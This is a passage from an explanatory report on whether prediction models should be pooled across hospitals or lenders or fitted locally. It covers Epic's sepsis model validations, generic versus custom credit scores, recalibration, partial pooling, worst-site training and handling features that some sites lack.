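The closest available answer comes from Tufts Medicine, a system of three Boston-area hospitals that ran version 2 without local training. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 there on 31,951 hospitalisations in 2024. That is within the range of the four locally trained models and only 0.03 below the result at Mass General Brigham, which is in the same region and had a similar sepsis rate.

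The two Boston results aren't strictly comparable. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, while Dutta and colleagues used the highest from any time before it. A longer window can raise but not lower the scores of patients with sepsis, so Dutta and colleagues' method would have given Tufts an AUROC of at least 0.86. But the hospitals have different patients, and the teams measured organ dysfunction differently. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that much of the improvement over version 1 came from something other than local training.

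When Tuttle and colleagues tested whether each individual score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC at Tufts fell to 0.62. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 in a similar test. Local training might explain some of this gap, but so might the way Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC. They calculated one for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared only patients at the same point in their stay. That is probably a harder test than ranking all the scores together.

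Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may explain why version 2 did about as well at their hospitals as in Epic's own tests, since models with fixed coefficients usually do worse at new sites. But the general form at Tufts also fell within Epic's range for version 2, roughly 0.83 to 0.88, so the better outcome label may also be part of the reason. A health system could find out whether local training improves predictions for its own patients by scoring them with both the general and the locally trained form and comparing the results.

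### Epic's other models

Patel, Crusco and colleagues collected 22 outside tests of Epic's models, published up to August 2025. The table compares Epic's own figures with the combined results of those tests and the range across their sites.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Combined AUROC elsewhere | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on a ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
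| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration and readmission models lost little on average, so a fixed model doesn't always do much worse than the results its vendor reports. Some of the low results come from unusual groups of patients. For example, the readmission model's AUROC of 0.51 comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital, while its AUROC in general hospital populations was 0.69 to 0.76. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, but the model's AUROC was still only 0.82 in the third, which covered more than 200,000 older adults.

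The combined figure for sepsis is based on 11 results from only three studies. Nine come from the nine-hospital study, and the other two come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods, so some patients are counted twice. The range of these results is more informative than their average.

An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for local training and has been validated at four health systems. The first point is fair, but the validation is evidence for the new model as a whole and can't show what local training contributed. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

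### A fixed model that worked elsewhere

Duke Health developed a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites, which was as good as or better than the AUROC of Epic's locally trained model at most of that model's sites.

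A sepsis model trained at another health system can therefore still perform well. But sepsis is easiest to predict in emergency departments. When Dutta and colleagues evaluated scores by location, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch also had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.177 to 0.252, similar to the 0.24 at Mass General Brigham, so it could produce many false alarms despite its high AUROC. Without a model trained at Summa for comparison, we can't tell how much accuracy Summa loses by using Duke's.

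### Guidance on local testing

Wong and colleagues note that health systems often adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline that both they and Dutta and colleagues followed, covers how to report studies of prediction models but doesn't require hospitals to run them. In February 2026, Wong and colleagues advised any health system adopting version 2 to validate it locally. In March 2026, Patel, Crusco and colleagues recommended running any Epic model silently before staff act on it, paying for continued monitoring and considering local training. None of these recommendations is legally binding. Singh had already called for more regulatory oversight of such software when the Michigan study came out in 2021.

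## Banks and lenders: generic scores and custom scores

A bank deciding whom to lend to can buy a score that someone else has fitted or fit its own, much as a hospital can when predicting sepsis.

A generic score estimates a person's risk of default from their credit file, the history of loans and repayments that credit bureaus collect from many lenders. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) calls this a generic credit history score. Any lender can buy the file, so its contents are shared features. A lender builds a custom score from its own borrowers' repayment records, and it can add local features, which are facts that only it knows, such as how money moves through their accounts.

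In lending, local features mostly describe existing customers, a limitation they rarely have in hospitals. For a new applicant, a bank may have little more than a credit file and an application form. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) predicts default from the account transactions of 129,789 borrowers at the Danish lender Nykredit. The model covers only people who have had a loan for at least 12 months, so the lender needs a separate model for everyone else.

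### The credit unions

The question first came up at American credit unions, small lenders owned by their members. *Applicability of generic linear scoring models in the US credit-union environment* (Overstreet and Bradley, 1996) reports that most credit unions didn't use scoring models because they had too few borrowers and too little money to develop their own.

Overstreet, Bradley and Kemp (1992), in *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models*, built linear scoring models for ten credit unions in the southeastern United States. They made a generic score from a weighted average of the coefficients in five of the models, then compared it with the other five credit unions' own models on held-out borrowers. The generic score did almost as well in every case.

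They explained this by the flat-maximum effect, which means that a linear model's predictions change little when its weights move some way from their best values. Lovie and Lovie (1986), in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, had argued that this is useful because people can choose a cheap model without losing much accuracy. Suppose two features have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5. A score that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with one that gives the first feature twice the weight, so the two scores rank borrowers almost identically.

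The effect doesn't protect a generic score when a risk factor's weight changes sign between lenders. If one lender's best weights are 1 and 1 and another's are 1 and −1, the correlation between the two scores is zero. A generic score should therefore work well where each risk factor affects risk in the same direction at every lender, even if its strength varies a good deal.

Desai, Overstreet and Crook (1996) got a less favourable result at three credit unions, where generic models did worse than custom ones, especially at identifying bad loans. When few loans go bad, a model can classify most loans correctly and still miss many of the bad ones, so overall accuracy can hide the mistakes that cost a lender most. *Credit Scoring Models in the Credit Union Environment* (1997) found that more flexible methods, neural networks and genetic algorithms, did not significantly beat conventional techniques,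 possibly because the data contained no important nonlinear variables that behaved consistently.

### One card in three countries

Unlike most of the hospital studies, *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration* (Andreeva, Ansell and Crook, 2017) measured the effect of dropping features separately from the effect of pooling records. It studied applicants for the same retail card in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany between November 1998 and December 1999. The data included 38, 60 and 75 variables for the three countries, but only 16 were available in all of them. Accounts counted as bad if they fell at least two months behind on payments.

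The team fitted logistic regressions on 70% of the accepted accounts and tested them on the rest. The table gives the AUROC in each country.

| Model | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all three, shared variables | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| The same, with an indicator for the country | 0.705 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| National model, shared variables | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
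| National model, all the country's variables | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Replacing the national coefficients with pooled ones lowered the AUROC by 0.003 to 0.008. Restricting the national models to shared variables lowered it by 0.015 in Belgium, 0.020 in the Netherlands and 0.050 in Germany. At least 70% of the total loss in each country therefore came from dropping the local variables. The German model gained the most from its local variables. It had 23 of them, including eight from a credit bureau. American lenders have bureau variables in common, but these variables were local here because the three countries' bureaus recorded different information.

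The pooled model had no advantage in precision to offset this loss. Even Belgium had about 2,200 bad accounts for training, so each country probably had well over the break-even sample size for 16 variables.

The strongest predictor was business type in Germany and the Netherlands but occupation in Belgium. But single applicants were riskier than married ones everywhere, and older applicants were safer than younger ones. Andreeva and colleagues think the flat-maximum effect made up for the remaining differences. That explanation fits the differences in coefficients but not those in features. Lovie and Lovie had also claimed that the number of predictors matters little, which is hard to reconcile with the German result.

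A small difference in AUROC can change who gets credit. When the team set each model to reject as many accounts as had gone bad, the pooled and national models gave different results for 7.7% of the Belgian accounts and about 5.5% of the Dutch and German ones. In Belgium, the people whom only the national model accepted were younger than those whom only the pooled model accepted (median age 25 versus 29) and more likely to be self-employed or living with their parents.

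Andreeva and colleagues also report that the pooled model caught 2,494 bad accounts and the national models caught 2,383 when each rejected 10% of good accounts. The pooled model's lead seems to rest on an error. They count 118 bad accounts caught by the Belgian model at that cut-off, but 256 at a cut-off that rejected fewer good accounts. A stricter cut-off can't catch fewer bad accounts, and if the Belgian figure is at least 256, the national models caught more in total.

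The three countries are neighbours with similar economies, so the loss from pooling coefficients may not stay small in a wider group. The paper mentions an earlier attempt at a European scorecard, by Platts and Howe, that did worse than national models. The national models did worse than models for individual loan portfolios.

Evidence on company failures is less informative. *Financial Distress Prediction in an International Context* (2017) tested the Z-score, a formula for predicting bankruptcy that Edward Altman developed in the 1960s. Its accuracy was about 75% in most countries and could rise above 90% with additional variables and country-specific coefficients. These two changes were made together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

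### Credit files and bank accounts

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), published by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, is the most direct recent test of account data. Zhao and Cochran started with 750,266 American consumers who had opened a new credit account in 2018 or 2019. For each, they had data from one of the three national credit bureaus and bank transactions from a data aggregator, a company that collects account records from many banks. They predicted whether the new account would have a serious delinquency, bankruptcy or similar default within 12 months.

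| Model | Credit file only | Credit file and bank-account data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Boosted trees | 0.883 | 0.885 |

Adding the bank data raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.003, while switching from logistic regression to boosted trees raised it by 0.017 or more. In a simulation where lenders approve anyone with a predicted risk below 3%, the bank data raised the approval rate by about half a percentage point from a baseline of 65%. All these gains were statistically significant.

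The study probably understates how much account data can help some borrowers. Its sample leans toward people with good credit scores and larger incomes, and the researchers excluded anyone without a score. About 32 million American adults had no score in 2020, so the shared features are largely missing for them. The researchers believe account data would have helped more if the sample had included more such people, but they couldn't test this.

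The study also doesn't compare generic scores with true custom ones. Zhao and Cochran fitted every model to customers of many lenders, and the bank data came from an aggregator that may not have covered all of a person's accounts. A bank with its own customers' complete records might gain more.

Account data may matter more for small businesses. Howell and Matsumoto (2025), in *Sharpening the Focus*, studied more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders. According to FinRegLab's (2025) summary, account data improved predictions particularly for young firms and for owners who often struggle to get credit.

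But more local data doesn't always improve predictions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) predicts default with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on customers' transactions. In tests of different combinations of three data sources, adding the third source to either the best pair or the second source alone lowered performance. Each transaction takes up about 14 tokens, the units of text the network reads, and the network can read only a limited number at once. A frequent but uninformative type of transaction can therefore crowd out a rare, useful one.

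### Pooling across competitors

Hospitals in a network can often combine their records, but banks compete for the same borrowers and have little reason to share theirs. A regulator can require them to report data. *Risk and risk management in the credit card industry* (Butaru, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses card data that an American regulator had collected from six large banks, covering about 6 million accounts at a time. A contractor acted as an intermediary between the banks and the researchers, who couldn't identify any customer or publish anything that might identify a bank.

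The researchers used the same 87 variables for every bank but fitted a separate model to each. Their decision trees predicted whether an account would become 90 days overdue within two quarters, and their average F1 score ranged from 64% to 82% across the banks. The one-month change in the share of the credit limit a customer had used ranked between second and fourth in importance at three banks, but between tenth and sixteenth at the other three.

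Butaru and colleagues conclude that no single model applies to all six banks, but they never fitted a single model to compare. Default may be harder to predict at some banks, and a tree can pick different variables from a closely related group with little effect on its predictions. The European card models also ranked their variables differently, yet pooling them reduced predictive performance very little. Still, with about 2 million records in a typical training set, these banks had little need for each other's data.

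Fraud detection should benefit more from pooling, since any one bank sees few examples of a new type of fraud. Researchers have turned to federated learning, in which institutions train a joint model by exchanging model updates instead of customer records. But the recent evidence is limited. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) simulates ten banks by dividing one public file of 284,807 card transactions, only 492 of them fraudulent. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) uses only synthetic transactions, with a different mix of fraud types at each institution.

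These simulations can test whether the training method works when fraud patterns differ, but they can't show what real banks with unequal records would gain, partly because the ten simulated banks all have the same columns. Methods exist for institutions that hold different features, but Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that few are in real use.

### One model for every bank by rule

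A regulator may want a single model even if separate ones would predict better. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and uses the results to set their capital requirements. Its rules require it to use the same set of models for every bank, so that differences in projected losses reflect differences in the banks' data.

*Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (Glasserman and Li, 2022) reports that five banks asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider their stress test results in 2020. The Federal Reserve rejected all five requests. Goldman Sachs said the models left out information about the quality of its mortgages, and Citizens Financial said they ignored agreements under which others share its losses. Most of the five objections amount to a complaint that the models dropped a feature.

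Glasserman and Li show that a pooled regression can also treat banks unfairly. Suppose a bank with poor computer systems loses 4% of its loans in a downturn and other banks lose 2%, regardless of what the loans are for. If the first bank has 40% of its loans in energy and the others have about 10%, the regression will attribute the extra losses to energy lending. It would then forecast a loss rate close to 4% for a well-run bank that moved 40% of its lending into energy, although that bank's true loss rate would still be 2%.

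Giving each bank its own intercept while fitting removes this distortion, as it did in the blood sugar example. Glasserman and Li then use the average intercept to forecast every bank. This makes the forecasts less accurate, because the one for the badly run bank will be too low. In public data on four types of loan, they found that this correction could change the estimates materially, but their data were much less detailed than the Federal Reserve's. The Federal Reserve has since opened the documentation of its 2026 models to public comment, which should make such problems easier to check.

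Andreeva and colleagues note that one reading of European anti-discrimination law would allow only a generic model in consumer lending, because national models treat applicants differently by country.

### Lenders see only the borrowers they approve

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, whereas a hospital can usually find out what happened to the patients it admitted, whatever their predicted risk. In the European card data, the lender had rejected 37% to 45% of applicants, and the models were trained only on those it accepted.

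This selection can make coefficients differ between lenders even when their applicants are identical. Suppose future repayment is X + Z plus noise, where X is an applicant's credit score and Z is what the lender knows from its own records. Among applicants, X and Z are unrelated and each follows a standard normal distribution. Two lenders each fit a model to their own borrowers using only X. A lender that approves people on X alone will get a coefficient of 1. A lender that approves everyone whose X + Z is above zero will get about 0.53, because anyone it approved with a poor credit score must have had good local records. This gives X and Z a correlation of −0.47 among its borrowers.

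A generic score fitted to both lenders' borrowers would have a coefficient on credit scores between 0.53 and 1. That would be too high for the second lender's borrowers and too low for its applicants, for whom the right coefficient is 1.

The coefficient also changes when the lender changes its policy. If the second lender stopped using its own records to approve loans, the coefficient among its new borrowers would rise to 1, even if the applicants stayed the same. Economic conditions have a similar effect. Butaru and colleagues refitted their models every six months on a moving two-year window, and found that variables such as unemployment and house prices mattered more in data up to 2012 than in data up to 2014.

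Banks also act on their predictions after lending. Three of the six banks cut credit limits 5 to 13 times as often on accounts that the models predicted would default as on accounts in general, while two rarely cut them. Lower limits keep those customers' balances down, so each bank's next model is trained on records that its own policy has altered.

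## Adjusting a shared model to each site

A hospital or bank that receives a pooled model can keep the shared features and adjust how the model turns them into a prediction. The simplest adjustment needs only the local rate of the outcome, while the most thorough one re-estimates every coefficient from local records.

### Correcting for the local outcome rate

Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance that an infection will resist an antibiotic, and 10% of the infections in its training data were resistant. At a hospital where 20% are resistant, that prediction is probably too low. The web version of the antibiotic tool lets a hospital enter its own resistance rate and then adjusts each prediction with this formula:

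logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), π_train is the resistance rate in the training data, and π_local is the hospital's own rate. In the example, the odds of resistance are 0.25 at the hospital and 0.11 in the training data, so the formula multiplies the patient's odds by 2.25, from 0.25 to 0.56. This raises the patient's predicted probability of resistance to 36%.

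The formula assumes that resistant infections have the same mix of features at every hospital, that susceptible ones do too, and that only the proportions of the two differ. Every patient's odds at a given hospital then change by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC there stay the same.

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the correction with leave-one-site-out validation. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The correction lowered the mean error from 0.044 to 0.033 across 20 combinations of hospital and model, and it reduced the error in 15 of them. Five of the 20 combinations had a local rate that differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, and in those the mean error fell from 0.061 to 0.037.

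These results are somewhat optimistic because the team used the exact resistance rate in the held-out data, whereas a real hospital would have to use an earlier year's rate. Even with the exact rate, three-quarters of the average error remained, so most of it came from something other than the overall rate.

The correction can also overshoot. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, resampled real patient records to create an ovarian cancer model for specialist centres, where 43% of patients had cancer. The model used age and a blood marker, CA125. In general hospitals, where 17% of patients had cancer, it predicted 3,126 cases when there were 1,629. Patients there were younger and had lower CA125, so the model's average predicted risk had already fallen to about 33%. The formula would still correct for the whole gap between 43% and 17%. By a rough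 calculation from the published coefficients, this would lower the average prediction to about 14%, which is too low.

### Re-estimating the intercept and slope

A site with some outcomes of its own can measure the remaining error directly. It takes the shared model's log-odds for each local patient and fits a logistic regression with that as the only feature:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_model)

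If the shared model is well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. According to *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, a value of b below 1 means the model's coefficients are too large for the new site. The site can also fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which takes less data. Neither version changes the ranking of patients, unless b is negative.

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, modelled death within five years of diagnosis using 50,985 English patients with this lung disease who were diagnosed outside London up to 2012. They then applied the model to 1,492 Londoners diagnosed later. It predicted that 75% would survive five years, but 81% did. Re-estimating the intercept on the Londoners' outcomes removed nearly all of this error.

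The team also tried refitting every coefficient on local patients alone. The North East had only 235 later patients, of whom about 59 died. The outside model was already well calibrated there, with an AUROC of 0.786. The refitted model had an AUROC of 0.727 and a calibration slope of 0.29, which means its predictions were far too extreme. Refitting on all 10,907 later patients in England avoided this problem, but it only did about as well as recalibration, with AUROCs of around 0.79 for both.

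Recalibration can also use old data. The original model overestimated later patients' risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. Recalibrating it to the most recent 30% of its own training data, without any new outcomes, reduced the overestimate to less than 1 point.

These patients differed mainly in their baseline risk. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated a case where a coefficient differed too. A quarter of the data came from the target population, where a feature had a coefficient of 0.5, compared with 0.9 elsewhere. Re-estimating only the intercept gave calibration slopes of 0.75 to 0.81, because it left the wrong coefficient in the model. Re-estimating the slope as well corrected the calibration on average, but the results varied a lot between simulated samples. Refitting on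 local data alone gave the lowest AUROC of all the methods.

A single slope can correct only so much, because it multiplies every coefficient by the same number. For example, the pooled model from hospitals A and B gives today's blood sugar a coefficient of 1.2, when it should be 0.2 at C. If the model also has a second, unrelated feature with variance 1 and a coefficient of 1 at every site, the best slope for C is about 0.51. This slope lowers the first coefficient to 0.61, but it also lowers the second to 0.51. The heterogeneity loss at C falls from 1.00 to 0.41, while a refit with plenty of data would remove all of it.

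*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* recommends re-estimating individual coefficients when the aim is accurate predictions for each type of patient. It adds that adjusting only the intercept is typically not enough if the original model came from a small sample, because that model is probably overfitted.

### When a refit becomes worthwhile

The number of local records needed depends on how many parameters the site re-estimates. *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) describes models that compare a person's brain measurements with those of a healthy population. With up to about 30 people at a new site, re-estimating only the intercept gave larger gains than re-estimating all four of the site's parameters. With about 50 or more, re-estimating all four did as well or better.

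Four is a small number of parameters, though. With 50 shared features, hospital A in the blood sugar example needed about 564 records, and the emergency departments where refitting worked well had tens of thousands.

### Partial pooling

A refit ignores the other sites' records, and a pooled fit ignores the differences between sites. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the data determine how far each site's coefficients can move from the common ones. With one feature x, the model for a patient at site k is

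y = (β₀ + b₀ₖ) + (β₁ + b₁ₖ) x + error

β₀ and β₁ are the common intercept and coefficient. The site's deviations from them, b₀ₖ and b₁ₖ, are its random intercept and random slope. The model treats these deviations as draws from normal distributions with mean zero and variances τ₀² and τ₁², and it estimates the variances from all the sites together.

If x has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², a site with n records gets approximately this coefficient:

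w × (coefficient from the site's own records) + (1 − w) × β₁, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ₁²)

A site's own records get more weight when it has many of them and when coefficients vary widely between sites. The table gives w for hospital C, where the noise variance without the steroid dose is 1.36.

| C's own records | Coefficients vary widely (τ₁ = 0.7) | Coefficients vary slightly (τ₁ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
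| 10 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The coefficients 1.6, 0.8 and 0.2 have an average of 0.87 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. With only 10 patients, C's estimate would average about 0.35, most of the way from 0.87 to its true value of 0.2. This assumes that the hospitals know τ₁, but three hospitals can estimate it only very roughly. If they underestimated it, the model would keep C's estimate too close to the others.

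Logistic models can have random effects too, and the apparent benefit can be large. Wynants and colleagues simulated 500 centres with identical patients but different baseline risks. The AUROC was 0.67 for an ordinary logistic regression and 0.79 for one that included each centre's estimated intercept. All of that gain came from comparing patients at different centres, because the model had only one predictor and both versions ranked the patients within a centre in the same order. The practical benefit was better calibration at each centre, which matters more to a doctor there than ranking patients across centres.

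### Partial pooling at a new site

A new site has no outcomes from which to estimate its deviations, so a random-effects model sets them to zero and predicts from the common coefficients. Any gain over ordinary pooled regression in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* could therefore come only from better estimates of those coefficients. An ordinary regression treats 100 patients at one hospital as independent, although they share whatever is unusual about the hospital. A random-effects model accounts for this when it weights the records.

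In the paper's simulations, a random intercept helped more when there were few training records relative to the number of predictors. With ten centres of equal size and ten predictors, it lowered the squared error at new centres by 12.5% when there were 50 training records in total, but by only 0.7% when there were 1,000. With 200 records, the reduction was 1.1% for 3 predictors and 16.7% for 50. Unequal centre sizes raised the gains slightly.

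A random slope helped further when a coefficient varied a lot across centres. When its standard deviation across centres was 2, a random intercept alone lowered the error by 1.8%, and a random intercept and slope together lowered it by 4.0%. When the standard deviation was 0.5, the random slope added almost nothing.

The researchers then predicted the logarithm of patients' length of stay in eICU. They ranked hospitals by how far their average stay was from the overall average, tested on the 20 farthest from it and trained on the next 10. At the test hospitals, the random-intercept model's squared error was 5.0% lower than ordinary regression's. At the hospitals that had supplied training data, where the model could use each hospital's own intercept, its error was 10.1% lower.

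The test was deliberately favourable, and the researchers say the 5% shouldn't be taken as typical. The training set had only 813 stays for 37 coefficients. The median test hospital had about 19 stays, and some had as few as two, so several probably looked unusual by chance. The random-intercept model won in all ten rounds of cross-validation, but each round used the same test patients, so this is much weaker evidence than ten independent wins.

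For a new site without outcomes, partial pooling is an easy improvement when training data are scarce and makes little difference otherwise. It also can't help C until C has records of its own, because C's prediction would still use the common coefficient.

Partial pooling normally pulls the estimates for a whole site toward those of the other sites. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching*, instead estimate the probability that each patient belongs to each of several types, and share information between sites within each type. A hospital whose patients differ overall from those at other sites can still use information from the similar patients there. The method requires the same variables at every site and assumes that the number of types is known. So far the evidence for it comes from simulations.

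### Weighting other sites' models

A site can also leave the other sites' models as they are and choose how much to rely on each. The multisite super learner from Bayly and colleagues does this for survival models, which predict the time until an event. It fits three types of model to each site's records, to the combined records and, if the target site has data, to the target's records. It then finds the non-negative weights with which the combined models best predict the outcomes of the target's patients, and scales those weights to add up to 1. Cross-validation ensures that no model predicts a patient it was trained on.

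In the five-site simulation, two of the four non-target sites had coefficients similar to the target's. The table compares errors when the two groups of sites differ moderately.

| Target patients available | Model fitted to the target's patients only | Multisite super learner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| 150 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The method gave more weight to the similar sites as the difference between the groups grew. Across all sample sizes and amounts of difference, its error never exceeded 0.035, less than half the pooled version's highest error. When the sites didn't differ, though, it was sometimes less stable than the alternatives, because 25 patients is a small sample for estimating so many weights.

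Without target patients, the method was no better than pooling, and it was worse when the sites differed a lot, with an error of 0.103 against 0.080 for pooling. When it has no such patients, it has to choose its weights by how well the models predict at the other sites, which can't show which of those sites resembles the target.

Bayly and colleagues also predicted the progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in 1,850 people at ten American research centres. The multisite super learner had a lower error than the pooled version at six centres, about the same error at three and a higher error at one. At the centre with the clearest gain, its error fell from 0.147 to 0.124 as the local sample grew from 0 to 100, while the pooled version's error was about 0.141.

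They say the method worked better at centres that closely matched another centre, but their examples don't all fit. One of the two closely matched centres they name is among the three that benefited little, and one of the two isolated centres is among the six that gained. With five predictors and as few as 29 dementia cases at a centre, the coefficients they used to measure similarity may be too noisy.

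The lack of a similar site can be a serious problem. In the blood sugar example, any weighted average of A's and B's models has a coefficient between 0.8 and 1.6, so C gets closest to 0.2 by putting all the weight on B. B's model would have an error of 1.72 at C, worse than the 1.40 from predicting C's average. C therefore needs to include a model trained on its own outcomes, which can take years to collect for dementia.

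### Training for the worst site

If a new site has no outcome data, the group can try to avoid very poor predictions there by using worst-site training, such as the antibiotic team's GroupDRO. This minimises the error at whichever training site has the highest error, whereas ordinary pooling minimises the average error over all patients.

The result depends on how the group measures "worst". The table shows the coefficient on today's blood sugar and the resulting errors when A, B and C all supply plenty of data.

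| Goal of the training | Coefficient | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error (ordinary pooling) | 0.87 | 2.18 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| Lowest error at the worst site | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Smallest gap from a site's own best model | 0.90 | 2.13 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Most variance explained at the worst site | 0.20 | 3.60 | 2.32 | 1.36 |

Minimising the highest error protects A at the expense of B and C. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) object that this goal can favour a group that is merely hard to predict. They instead compare each group's error with the lowest it could achieve. In the blood sugar example, this stops the training from trying to make up for the missing steroid dose, which no coefficient can do. But the method requires first estimating the lowest achievable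 error at each site, which is difficult at small sites.

In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) maximise the explained variance instead. They prove that the best model by this measure is a weighted average of the sites' models, with weights that depend on the new site's features but not its outcomes. Here the method puts all the weight on C, whose coefficient is closest to zero, which makes predictions for A much worse. If two sites' coefficients had opposite signs, the method would set the blood sugar coefficient to zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can be too cautious, and they let users narrow the range of possible sites that the method covers.

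Methods designed for robustness didn't consistently beat ordinary training on real data in either the antibiotic project or TableShift, so there is little reason to expect much from worst-site training. It may still suit a group that cares more about avoiding one very bad result than about average accuracy.

### What adjustment can't recover

These methods all use the same shared features, so they can reduce the heterogeneity loss but not the feature loss. The table compares them at hospitals A and C, starting from the model that A and B trained together. It assumes plenty of local data for the methods that use it.

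| Model | Error at A | Error at C |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model from A and B, unchanged | 1.80 | 2.36 |
| Corrected for the local average | 1.80 | 2.36 |
| Best weighting of A's and B's models | 1.64 | 1.72 |
| Slope re-estimated, refitted or partially pooled | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Local model with the steroid dose | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correcting the average does nothing here because the hospitals' averages are equal. The missing steroid dose relates to blood sugar differently at A than at C, and re-estimating the coefficient at each hospital accounts for that difference. This helps C far more than A.

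The rest of the loss remains because every adjusted model still gives the same prediction to two patients with the same blood sugar but different steroid doses. Konti and colleagues prove that, under any measure of error, dropping a feature can't improve the best achievable model.

Hospital A already records steroid doses, so it loses the remaining 0.64 only because the shared list omits them. Hospital C can't recover its remaining 0.36 until it digitizes its paper drug records.

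## Methods that learn from sites with unequal feature sets

The group could train on the union of the feature sets, meaning every feature that any site records. This would keep A's steroid doses even though C lacks them, but the group would need a way to handle the missing values.

### One table with gaps

The simplest method is to stack all the records in one table, with a column for every feature, and leave the dose blank for C's patients. Boosted trees can usually train on this table directly, because at each split they learn which branch to use for patients with no value. A regression needs a number in every cell, so the analyst can fill in the average dose, which is zero in the blood sugar example, and can also give blood sugar a separate coefficient for patients with no recorded dose.

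The table shows the squared errors when A, B and C supply equal and plentiful data.

| Model | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features only | 2.18 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| All features, with zeros for C's doses | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.64 |
| The same, with a separate blood sugar coefficient where the dose is missing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

Keeping the dose column helps all three hospitals, even though hospital C has no dose data. Wiens and colleagues found something similar with gut infections, where a model that filled in missing features with zeros performed best or nearly best at every hospital.

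The separate coefficient suits C only because no other hospital is without dose data, so an empty dose cell identifies C. Suppose hospital D, whose doctors use steroids as A's do, also keeps its doses on paper. When D starts using the model, it gets C's coefficient of 0.2, although the right value for D is 1.6, and its error is 3.60. The model with only the shared features would have an error of 2.18 at D.

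Leave-one-site-out validation is a poor check for this problem. When the group leaves out hospital C, every patient in the training data has a recorded dose, so the model never learns how to predict without one. A fair test would need a second hospital that also doesn't record doses.

If dangerously high blood sugar is more common at C, the model can also raise the predicted risk of everyone with an empty dose cell. The X-ray networks that could recognise hospitals had a similar shortcut available. An empty cell at A might mean that the patient got no steroids, while at C it means that nobody typed in the dose. The group should enter a zero in the first case and leave only the second blank.

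### Filling the gaps from other sites

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate based on the patient's other features. The analyst normally learns the relationships between features from patients who have all of them, and C has no such patients.

The group could borrow the relation from A and B. Across those two hospitals, the dose rises by an average of 0.2 units for each unit of blood sugar. If the group fills C's gaps this way and applies the full model, the prediction for a patient at C is

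X + 0.2X = 1.2X

This is the same prediction the pooled model from A and B made from blood sugar alone, so the imputed column adds no information and the error at C is still 2.36. A more flexible method, such as a random forest, would have the same problem because it would also learn how doctors at A and B set doses. Applying this relation between blood sugar and dose to C assumes that it is the same at every hospital. If it were, the coefficients on blood sugar would not have differed.

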